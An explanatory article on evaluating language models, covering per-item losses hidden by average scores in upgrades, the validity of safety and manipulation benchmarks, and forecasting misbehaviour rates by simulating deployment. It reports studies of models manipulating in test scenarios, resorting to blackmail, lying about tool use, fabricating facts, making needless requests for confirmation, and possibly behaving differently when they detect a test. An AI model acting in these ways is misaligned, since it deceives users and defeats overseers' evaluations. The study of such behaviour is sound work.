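A company that builds a product on a commercial language model often has to replace the model because the developer, which runs it on its own computers, eventually switches it off. Every request to the model then fails. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models, and will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. Developers retire models partly because keeping old ones available is expensive. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

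Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They say such replacements happen about every 12 months. They compared candidate models by estimated share of correct answers on 200 public questions and 51 of their own, and dropped any model they couldn't confidently call more accurate than the old one on both sets.

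Many developers seem to test less than that. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and only 4.5% of the messages describing them mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Programmers don't always mention their tests, so the share who tested the new model is probably higher.

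Companies have a good reason to rely on averages, because they are easy to measure. Running 900 questions once gives the average accuracy with a standard error of less than 2 points. But one run gives very little information about any single question, because the same model can answer it correctly one time and wrongly the next.

### How gains and losses cancel

Suppose that a company has 100 test questions. On 12 of them, the new model's chance of a correct answer is 80%, up from 30% with the old model. On 8 others it is 40%, down from 90%, and on the remaining 80 it hasn't changed. The change in the average is

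$$\Delta = \frac{12 \times 50 - 8 \times 50}{100} = +2 \text{ points}$$

An upgrade that made every question 2 points easier would have the same average. A customer who mostly asks questions like the 8 would be happy with that upgrade but angry about the first one.

It is a mistake to expect a 2-point gain in the average to hold for each question, or for each customer's questions. This masking differs from a Simpson's reversal because both versions answer the same questions, just as all the image classifiers classified the same pictures, so the average can't rise if the new model does worse on every question.

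### Fifty runs per item

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how much of this cancelling happens in real upgrades. They tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public items: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Each model answered each item 50 times with the same settings.

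To decide whether an item had reliably changed between two models, they used three criteria and then checked the whole procedure.

1. Fisher's exact test compares the two counts of correct answers, such as 40 out of 50 and 25 out of 50. It gives the probability (the p-value) of a difference at least that unlikely if both models had the same chance of being right.
2. With hundreds of items, some will look significant by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $0.05\,k/n$, and accepts everything up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted items to about 5%.
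3. The share of correct answers must differ by at least 20 percentage points.
4. As a check, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 results, dealt them at random into two sets of 50 and ran the whole classification again. They did this 1,000 times. In every comparison, at least 95% of these reshuffles produced no reliable changes at all.

These criteria are strict. On the knowledge questions, 68 of the 500 items met the first two criteria between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which puts the p-value cutoff at about 0.007. An item that fell from 80% to 50% would count as reliably worse, but one that fell to 56% would not. The 20-point minimum removed only two more items.

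Xu and Wu called an item practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero. An item could therefore count as equivalent despite a small loss, such as a fall from 100% to 92%. They classed everything else as inconclusive.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably worsened | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
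|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
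| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

All three averages rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but scores got reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the items on each test. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the averages for mathematics and instructions fell, but scores improved on 9.0% of the mathematics items and 6.7% of the instruction items.

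The second upgrade also seems to have undone some of the changes from the first. In mathematics, results changed reliably on 23% of the problems in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but differed reliably on only 15% between GPT-5.4 and Sol.

A company that runs its tests once would have trouble finding the items that got worse. When Xu and Wu picked one run per item at random, 175 answers across the nine comparisons went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were among the 202 cases where an item had reliably worsened, so the single runs missed the other 115.

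### Strict and loose scoring

Sol's average score for instruction following was 3.9 points below GPT-5.5's under strict scoring and 0.04 points below it under loose scoring. In strict scoring, a program checks each answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring applies the same checks after removing a fixed set of formatting differences.

Formatting therefore accounted for nearly all of the loss. Out of 15,000 answers, the number that failed only because of their format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that were wrong in substance rose only from 4,528 to 4,534. A broken format can be as bad as a wrong answer for a company whose software reads the answers automatically, though a person reading them might not notice it.

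The 0.04-point change under loose scoring is also an average, so it could combine gains and losses that offset each other. Xu and Wu sorted items into improved and worsened only under strict scoring.

### What the items say about a customer's questions

Xu and Wu chose tests with many items that were neither trivial nor hopeless for the models. They screened eleven candidates and required at least 35% of the sampled items to have an accuracy between 10% and 90% for at least one model. Several popular benchmarks failed, including MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where only 2 of 30 items qualified. An item that every version gets right every time can't show a change, so the share of worsened items would probably be lower on a test with many such items, or in a product whose users ask easy questions. Even on the chosen tests, more than half of the items were practically equivalent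 in every comparison.

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant search results were, using the same prompt for each version. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did on both datasets (54% against 47%, and 62% against 59%), but 5.7% of the judgements went from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe this percentage as a share of the older model's correct judgements, although their figures for other upgrades add up only if such percentages are shares of all judgements.

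Sometimes even the average score on a company's own tasks falls when scores on public tests rise. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that two GPT-5.6 models beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests of AI agents, but every GPT-5.6 configuration scored lower than its GPT-5.5 counterpart on 711 private business workflows. Toloka sells AI evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that public tests aren't enough.

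Most customers care less about single items than about groups of items, such as medical questions, and gains and losses can cancel within a group too. If the 5% of knowledge questions that got worse were spread evenly over the subjects, every subject could still have improved. In Xu and Wu's breakdown by subject, the medical score fell by 3.2 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while the average for all subjects rose by 2.3. But there were only 57 medical questions, so two going from always right to always wrong would be enough to cause that fall. With Sol, the medical score rose by 6.2 points.

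*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) offers better evidence that an upgrade can make a model worse at a whole subject, because it used 500 questions in each of four subjects. Cacioli ran each question ten times on two pairs of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but in physics about two questions improved for every three that got worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, but law was the subject that got worse, with four questions improving for every five that declined. The differences between subjects were statistically significant in both pairs. These models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

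### Answers that flip without an upgrade

A question can also become harder for a model even when neither has changed. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of ordinary test questions. They asked each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them, using ten different strings.

On MMLU-Pro, the nonsense lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 2.1 points and raised GPT-5.5's by 0.3. But on the tenth of the questions where it did the most harm, accuracy fell by 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.0 points for GPT-5.5. The worst tenth of any noisy set of results will look bad, so these figures exclude the drop that Zhang and colleagues estimated would happen by chance. Other questions became easier, so the two models' averages hardly moved. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average, however, rose by 8.5 points on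 GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

The questions affected by an upgrade differed from model to model. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between the changes on the same MMLU-Pro questions was 0.00. A model's results tended to change more on questions it was already unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would improve or worsen.

This suggests that some of the items that got worse in Xu and Wu's results may not involve any lost knowledge or skill. The new model may just respond badly to one particular wording. If so, a company that rephrased the question might see that loss disappear and another appear elsewhere. Sensitivity to wording probably explains less of the change in Xu and Wu's data than Zhang's figures suggest, because Xu and Wu let the models reason at medium effort, while Zhang and colleagues mostly turned reasoning off or kept it minimal.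 Even a low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, although some questions still got much worse at high effort.

### Looking for a warning signal

If a company could tell which answers an upgrade was likely to make wrong, it could have a person check them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several possible signals of such losses on five upgrades of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They looked for questions that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Each model answered each question only once, so some of these losses may not reflect a reliable change.

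The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives to its own answer. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, low confidence identified the new model's mistakes well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85. Among all the questions, the AUC for finding losses fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because low confidence also flags the many questions that both versions get wrong, which aren't losses. A company usually has to work with the lower range, since it doesn't know which of the old model's answers to its users were right.

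Confidence was a weaker predictor on the harder mathematics and programming tests. On these tests, adding a comparison of the two versions often improved the predictions, though only for some upgrades. One such comparison was how much more probability the new model assigned to its answer than the old model assigned to that same answer. Combining several comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

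Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repairs some losses but gives up some of the new model's gains. Only one of the three cases they discuss had a clear net benefit, 1.8 points, or three programming problems out of 164, and they had picked the signals after seeing the results. Most of these signals also require access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have, and those customers can use the old version only until its shutdown date.

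## Safety benchmarks and behaviour in other settings

A test of mathematics or programming measures what a model can do. For safety, people also need to know what it tends to do, such as how often it will mislead a customer when that would help close a sale. Researchers call this a *propensity*. The two are related, because a model that can't write a convincing lie won't fool many people, but a model that could lie very well may almost never do so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes what people believe and do, in experiments with people in the US, the UK and India.

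Developers want to predict how a model tends to behave before they release it, because afterwards their users suffer from any misbehaviour they didn't foresee. But a new model has no users yet, and some kinds of misbehaviour occur only a few times in 100,000 replies. Developers therefore write tests that tempt or provoke the model, and report the average result. Anyone who chooses a model by that average assumes that the model that behaves best on the tests will also behave best elsewhere.

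An early worry was that average scores on safety benchmarks mostly measure capability. In 2024 Ren and colleagues found that model rankings on many of these benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. They called the problem "safetywashing", because a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety. Later studies suggest that the correlation depends on the benchmark and on how researchers score it.

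### What a safety score rewards

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one, R-Judge, a model reads 571 records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. *Specificity* is the share of safe records that the model labels safe. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

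Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, had a rank correlation of +0.71 with balanced accuracy but only +0.16 with specificity. The same answers can therefore appear related or unrelated to capability, depending on which metric is used to score them.

The results for a few of the models help explain why. AgentHarm is another of the four benchmarks, and higher scores on it indicate safer behaviour.

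| Model | GPQA (science) | R-Judge specificity | R-Judge balanced accuracy | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 44% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 77% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Llama 3.1 8B labelled nearly everything unsafe. Mistral Nemo, which has about as little scientific knowledge, tended to label records safe. It labelled 80% of the harmless records correctly, but its balanced accuracy of 0.63 implies that it identified only 46% of the unsafe ones. Specificity depends heavily on how readily a model labels records unsafe, and weak models can differ widely in that. Telling safe from unsafe records is a skill, so balanced accuracy unsurprisingly rises with knowledge.

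R-Judge's official score is the F1 for identifying unsafe records, which gives no direct credit for correctly labelling a record safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

AgentHarm has a different weakness. It tests agents on harmful multi-step tasks, and the safety score is one minus the share of grading criteria the agent meets, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models with results on both tests, but the score doesn't show how much of this came from refusing and how much from incompetence.

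### A trade-off among seven models

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between specificity on R-Judge and safety on AgentHarm. When they had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64. A possible reason for such a trade-off is that a cautious model refuses harmful tasks but also labels harmless activity as dangerous.

They then drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would show a correlation that strong about as often, and one of at least 0.64 about one time in seven. A small panel can therefore produce a false finding as easily as it can miss a real one. The correlation for all 18 models also depends on which developers are included, since leaving out one developer's models can move it to −0.22 or +0.39.

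A small panel of models can mislead even when its results aren't due to chance. The correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models, and unrelated scores would rarely produce a correlation that high. But those nine were probably a different kind of model from the later ones, so the relation may have been real among them and still have predicted poorly for other models.

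Combining models from different developers seems to have had little effect on the correlations between capability and safety. Wang and colleagues put 40 models in fictional scenarios where they could resort to blackmail or leak secrets. Capability correlated at −0.16 with good behaviour across all the models, and at −0.14 on average within developers. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), the figures were +0.34 and +0.26. The averages within developers come from only six companies, some with as few as four models, so they could hide large differences between companies.

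### Tests of the same concept

Wang's benchmarks were meant to measure different things, so some disagreement was to be expected. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmarks agree when they are supposed to measure the same thing. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, discarded the eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings, and grouped the rest by concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal.

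Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe text, some pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated. On average, the correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety.

Desai and colleagues tested whether release dates could explain this, as they explain part of the agreement among capability benchmarks, by repeating the analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. Eight of their nine main results held in both halves, and the ninth weakened only because the samples were smaller. The gap between capability and safety was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones. If the gap came mainly from mixing old and new models, it should have shrunk in both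 halves, although each half still covers a range of dates.

Agreement between benchmarks often depended more on how researchers scored them than on their subject. Benchmarks on which another language model grades free-text answers tended to agree with one another regardless of subject. Tests of racial bias and gender bias from the same benchmark also agreed with each other far more than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks did.

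Some benchmarks probably measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a popular test of bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the rankings were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5.

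Ren's result gets only modest support. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference was just 0.04. Refusal tests more clearly measure something other than capability. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so scores for refusing correctly and for avoiding needless refusals had a correlation of −0.42. Averaging the two scores could give the same result for a model that refuses nearly everything and one that refuses almost nothing.

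### Manipulation and persuasion

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in situations where manipulation could pay. In five of them, a model could:

- overstate how much it valued something that it was dividing with a partner
- argue for a false claim in front of three jurors
- keep its own tokens while other villagers paid into a common pool
- sell a product with known defects
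- favour one candidate on a hiring committee because of a private connection

The researchers ranked the models in each situation by how much each model manipulated when the instructions allowed it. Across the ten pairs of situations, the average rank correlation was 0.055. Four of the correlations were negative, and none of the ten exceeded 0.55. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales.

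With only six models, the average correlation could be low by chance. If the scores are roughly normal and every pair of situations has the same true correlation, an average as low as 0.055 would occur about one time in six when the true correlation is 0.3, and about one time in twenty when it is 0.5. The study is therefore good evidence against a strong general tendency to manipulate, but weak evidence against a modest one.

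A larger comparison also found little agreement. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* adapted nine published methods and applied them to the same 15 models. The average rank correlation among the eight methods with reliable results was 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

Part of the disagreement came from refusals. The study scored a refused attempt as zero, so a model that declined to act as a con artist ranked as a poor persuader. This makes sense if the aim is to describe how the model will behave for users, but it mixes ability with willingness. Refusals lowered the average correlation by about a quarter, but even without them it would have been only about 0.33.

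Results for persuasion methods based on honest argument agreed moderately with one another, and most of them tracked general capability. Results for methods based on manipulation did not agree with those results or with one another.

However, scores on some manipulation tests seem to rise with general ability. On *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, the four models with the highest manipulation scores were largely those that ranked highest for general ability. GPT-5.4 was the exception, with high ability but less manipulation, perhaps because of its safety training.

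### Why the rankings change

Random noise is a poor explanation for most of this. In the persuasion study, a method counted as reliable only if scores from two halves of its test items matched closely enough to give a reliability of at least 0.80. To estimate what a correlation would be without noise, statisticians divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Even if every method had a reliability of 0.80, this correction would raise the average correlation only from 0.25 to about 0.31.

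*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares how noise and context affect the way Llama 3.3 70B ranks 15 countries on various traits. Rewording the prompts produced statistically significant changes in 8.9% of the results, while moving the model to another deployment context did so in 35.6%. But a statistically significant change can be small. The new context left most of the order intact, and on subjective traits the rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.92.

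The small number of models is a good explanation for why Wang's trade-off vanished, and it makes Zaman's result much more uncertain. It is a weaker explanation for the results of the persuasion study, which had 15 models, and Desai's study, which had 53.

The best-supported explanation is that the tests measure different things under the same name. Zaman's debate score measures how far the jurors' beliefs move, which depends on the model's skill. The village score counts the tokens a model keeps, and keeping them takes no skill. Manipulation also depended mostly on the instructions in the village, but on how far the jurors already leaned towards the claim in the debate.

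Models can behave consistently across two tests that measure nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues found that, after adjusting for capability, safety on AgentHarm correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, though they use different prompts and grading. The interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models have no stable tendencies.

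Zaman and colleagues suggest that models have no stable propensity to manipulate, but their data can't rule out several narrow propensities. In a sixth situation, models sorted a person's email under a hidden instruction to bury messages on some topic. Claude buried almost none, even when the instructions allowed manipulation and four of the other five models often buried messages. Yet on the tasks that involved making false or slanted claims, Claude was in the middle of the group. A forecast based only on Claude's average would have been poor for the email task, even though its behaviour there was very consistent.

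A single general ability could account for most of the correlation between capability benchmarks. None of these studies found a comparable general factor for safety, so an average of safety scores is a weaker basis for predicting the score on a test that isn't included in it.

### Training that helps on average

A safety average can also hide the side effects of training. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models on BBQ's gender questions to reduce gender bias, then tested them on nine kinds of bias. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, like the one about Maria and John, and the other half include enough information for a definite answer.

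With both halves combined, accuracy improved on most kinds of bias, including ones that the training hadn't targeted. On the ambiguous questions alone, accuracy fell significantly on physical appearance in all three models, and it also fell on sexual orientation and disability.

Gains and losses cancel out here, as they do when a company upgrades its model, but these losses fall on a group of questions that anyone could have named in advance. Those questions also matter most for stereotypes, because a wrong answer means the model picked a person without any evidence.

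Training a model directly on cases like those in a test can also weaken the link between its score and its behaviour elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that, in experiments on older Claude models, such training improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who had seen only the improved score would have expected better audit results than the model achieved.

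### Forecasts compared with real use

The most direct check is to publish a forecast and compare it with what the model does after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using a four-step method.

1. Take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
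2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check the replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

This makes the prompts more like what users write than those in ordinary safety tests, and makes the model less likely to detect that it is being tested. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Models could therefore behave differently in tests, though this result doesn't prove that they do.

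The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
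| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a pooled correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with the previous model's rates, so assuming no change gave almost the same correlation as forecasting.

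A developer needs to know how the rate of each kind of misbehaviour will change. The correlation between the forecast and actual changes from GPT-5.2's rates, again on a logarithmic scale, is only about 0.40. Without calculator hacking it is about 0.73, so one very bad forecast accounts for much of the difference. Both changes are measured from the same GPT-5.2 rates, so errors in those rates probably make these two correlations a little too high.

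By the team's own measure, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change. They did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the other 9. But assuming no change necessarily does badly when a rate changes a lot, and nobody knows beforehand which rates will.

The simulation looks better when compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Across the three releases, there were 13 large changes in types of content that both methods covered. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the usual tests in 7. Three of the tests' six errors were on extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the tests couldn't predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

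OpenAI filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release, and they weren't significantly better than either the usual tests or assuming no change. The forecasts in the table come from an improved simulation that the team finished after release, but before anyone on it had looked at the outcomes.

Most of the largest errors seem to come from the simulation. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own users' conversations, the simulated rates still differed from the real ones, probably because the simulation didn't fully reproduce ChatGPT's software and tools. They estimate that with a full reproduction, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. Better engineering could therefore reduce the errors a lot, at least while people keep using the models in similar ways.

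Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can try the method on public ones. Using WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the simulation correctly predicted in about 64% of cases which of two models would misbehave more often. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations.

OpenAI has since used the method for other releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. It uses a simulation to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

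OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is a forecast only for coding work at OpenAI. In a note added six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

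## Testing a forecast for a single group

A forecast that works on pooled data may fail for the specific group a decision concerns. People can check this by comparing the forecast with outcomes from that group. These outcomes are often scarce, so they also have to decide how far to trust a few dozen cases.

### A procedure

1. Name the decision and its group. A hospital that wants software for children's X-rays should compare classifiers it could actually buy, on pictures of children.
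2. Hold out data from that group. Nobody should have used these cases to fit the forecast, to choose its inputs or to decide which group to examine. If the forecast is about the future, the held-out outcomes should be later than the data behind it.
3. Compare the forecast with a simple baseline on the held-out data. For errors, the baseline can be the group's past average, or an assumption of no change. For rankings, count the share of pairs that the forecast puts in the right order, and compare it with a cheap rule such as choosing the newest model.
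4. Fit a line that predicts the actual outcomes $y$ from the forecasts $\hat{y}$, and test whether its intercept and slope differ from those of a perfect forecast:

$$y = a + b\,\hat{y}$$

A perfect forecast has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If $b$ is 1 and $a$ is −3, every forecast is 3 points too high, and subtracting 3 corrects them. If $b$ is 0.5, only half of any predicted lead appears in the outcomes. A negative $b$ means that cases with higher forecasts tend to have lower outcomes. When $b$ is far from 1, the average error in the group is a better measure of overall bias than $a$, which describes a case with a forecast of zero.

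In the invented example of three cohorts with a slope of 0.2, $b$ is 0.21 for the pooled line within the middle cohort. With 20 members, its standard error is about 0.23. Twenty members are enough to show that the pooled line exaggerates differences, because 0.21 is more than three standard errors below 1, but too few to show that the predictor has any value. With 100 members, the standard error falls to about 0.10, and the predictor's small value is barely detectable.

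### Why R² can't settle the matter

Analysts use the name R² for two calculations that can disagree on new data. One is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. It doesn't measure errors in level, so forecasts that are all 30 points too high get the same R² as correct ones. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so forecasts that rise when outcomes fall can still get a high R².

R² for a single group can mean the squared correlation between forecast and outcome, or one minus the forecast's average squared error divided by the variance of the outcome within the group. The second version falls below zero when the forecast does worse than guessing the group's average. For the middle cohort, the squared correlation is 0.04 and the second version is −0.51, although the same line has an R² of 0.91 on the pooled data.

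A low R² doesn't prove that the forecast is bad, either. Range restriction alone can produce one, and the standard correction doesn't help here because it assumes the line that the analyst wants to test.

### Small groups are noisy

People have good reason to prefer averages, because small samples often mislead. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) divides a college physics test into seven topics. The language model Qwen3-14B scored 70% overall, and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 59%. But the smaller model did better on special relativity (71% to 57%) and electromagnetism (83% to 67%), which Uzunoğlu and colleagues present as strengths that the overall score hides.

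Judging by their shares of the test, special relativity had about 14 questions and electromagnetism about 6. The smaller model therefore led by only two questions on special relativity and one on electromagnetism. For work on electromagnetism, the model with the higher overall score is probably still the better choice.

Running a model many times on each question makes its score on those questions more precise, but six questions are still a tiny sample of a subject.

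### Partial pooling

Suppose a hospital uses data on all patients to forecast that a classifier will be right on 90% of X-rays. On 50 X-rays of children, the classifier gets 38 right, or 76%. If its true accuracy for children were 90%, it would get 38 or fewer right only about 0.3% of the time, so the forecast is probably too high for children. But 76% is probably too low, because it has a standard error of 6 points and the forecast for all patients is higher.

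Partial pooling combines the two figures. The weight on the group's own data is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of groups' true accuracies around their forecasts, and $\sigma^2/n$ is the sampling variance of the group's average. The estimate is the forecast plus $w$ times the observed figure minus the forecast, or $\text{forecast} + w(\text{observed} - \text{forecast})$. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) derives this formula from the assumption that the groups' true values and the sampling errors follow bell curves.

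If $\tau$ is 5 points, $\tau^2$ is 25. For an observed accuracy of 76%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.76 × 0.24, or 1,824 in squared points. With 50 tests, $\sigma^2/n$ is about 36.5. The weight is then 25/(25 + 36.5), or 0.41, and the estimate is 90 − 0.41 × (90 − 76), or about 84%.

| Tests in the group | Sampling variance | Weight on the group's own data | Estimate | Remaining uncertainty (SD, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
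| 50 | 36.5 | 0.41 | 84.3% | 3.9 |
| 500 | 3.6 | 0.87 | 77.8% | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 76.2% | 0.6 |

The pooled forecast has the same weight as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra tests, which is 73 in this example. *DIAG* (2026) uses this form of the formula to estimate, for each topic, how often a question to a language model will yield a pair of answers usable for training.

The hospital can estimate $\tau$ from its other groups. If their observed gaps from the forecast have a standard deviation of 7.8 points, and sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 6, then $\tau$ is √(7.8² − 6²), or about 5. With only a few groups, this estimate will be rough.

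Fogliato and Akpinar (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested partial pooling on language models' accuracy by topic. Partial pooling had consistently smaller errors than either the topic's own average or a regression based on other topics. Its confidence intervals were also narrower than the average's, and they contained the true value about as often as they should.

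Partial pooling can mislead if there is a specific reason to expect a group to differ from the others. The formula treats children as one more draw from the same bell curve as the other groups. If the classifier relies on a feature that children's X-rays lack, the other groups are a poor guide, and pulling the estimate towards 90% understates a dangerous failure. In that case, the hospital should collect more children's X-rays before it relies on either figure.

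### Testing many slices

A hospital worried about such failures may check every scanner, age band and ward. If it tests 100 groups at the 5% level and none has a real problem, about five will still look like failures by chance. With 50 X-rays in each group and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the worst group will typically score about 79%.

Fixing a short list of slices in advance limits the number of tests and prevents anyone from redrawing a slice's borders after seeing where the errors fall. The list should be based on reasons to expect errors, such as a scanner that was missing from the training data.

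The hospital can also require stronger evidence before it flags a slice. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 slices is tested at the 0.05% level. This nearly eliminates false alarms but misses many real failures. If a slice's true accuracy is 76%, a test for a shortfall on 50 X-rays has about a 79% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, but only about a 30% chance at the 0.05% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Xu and Wu used on language-model upgrades, is less strict.

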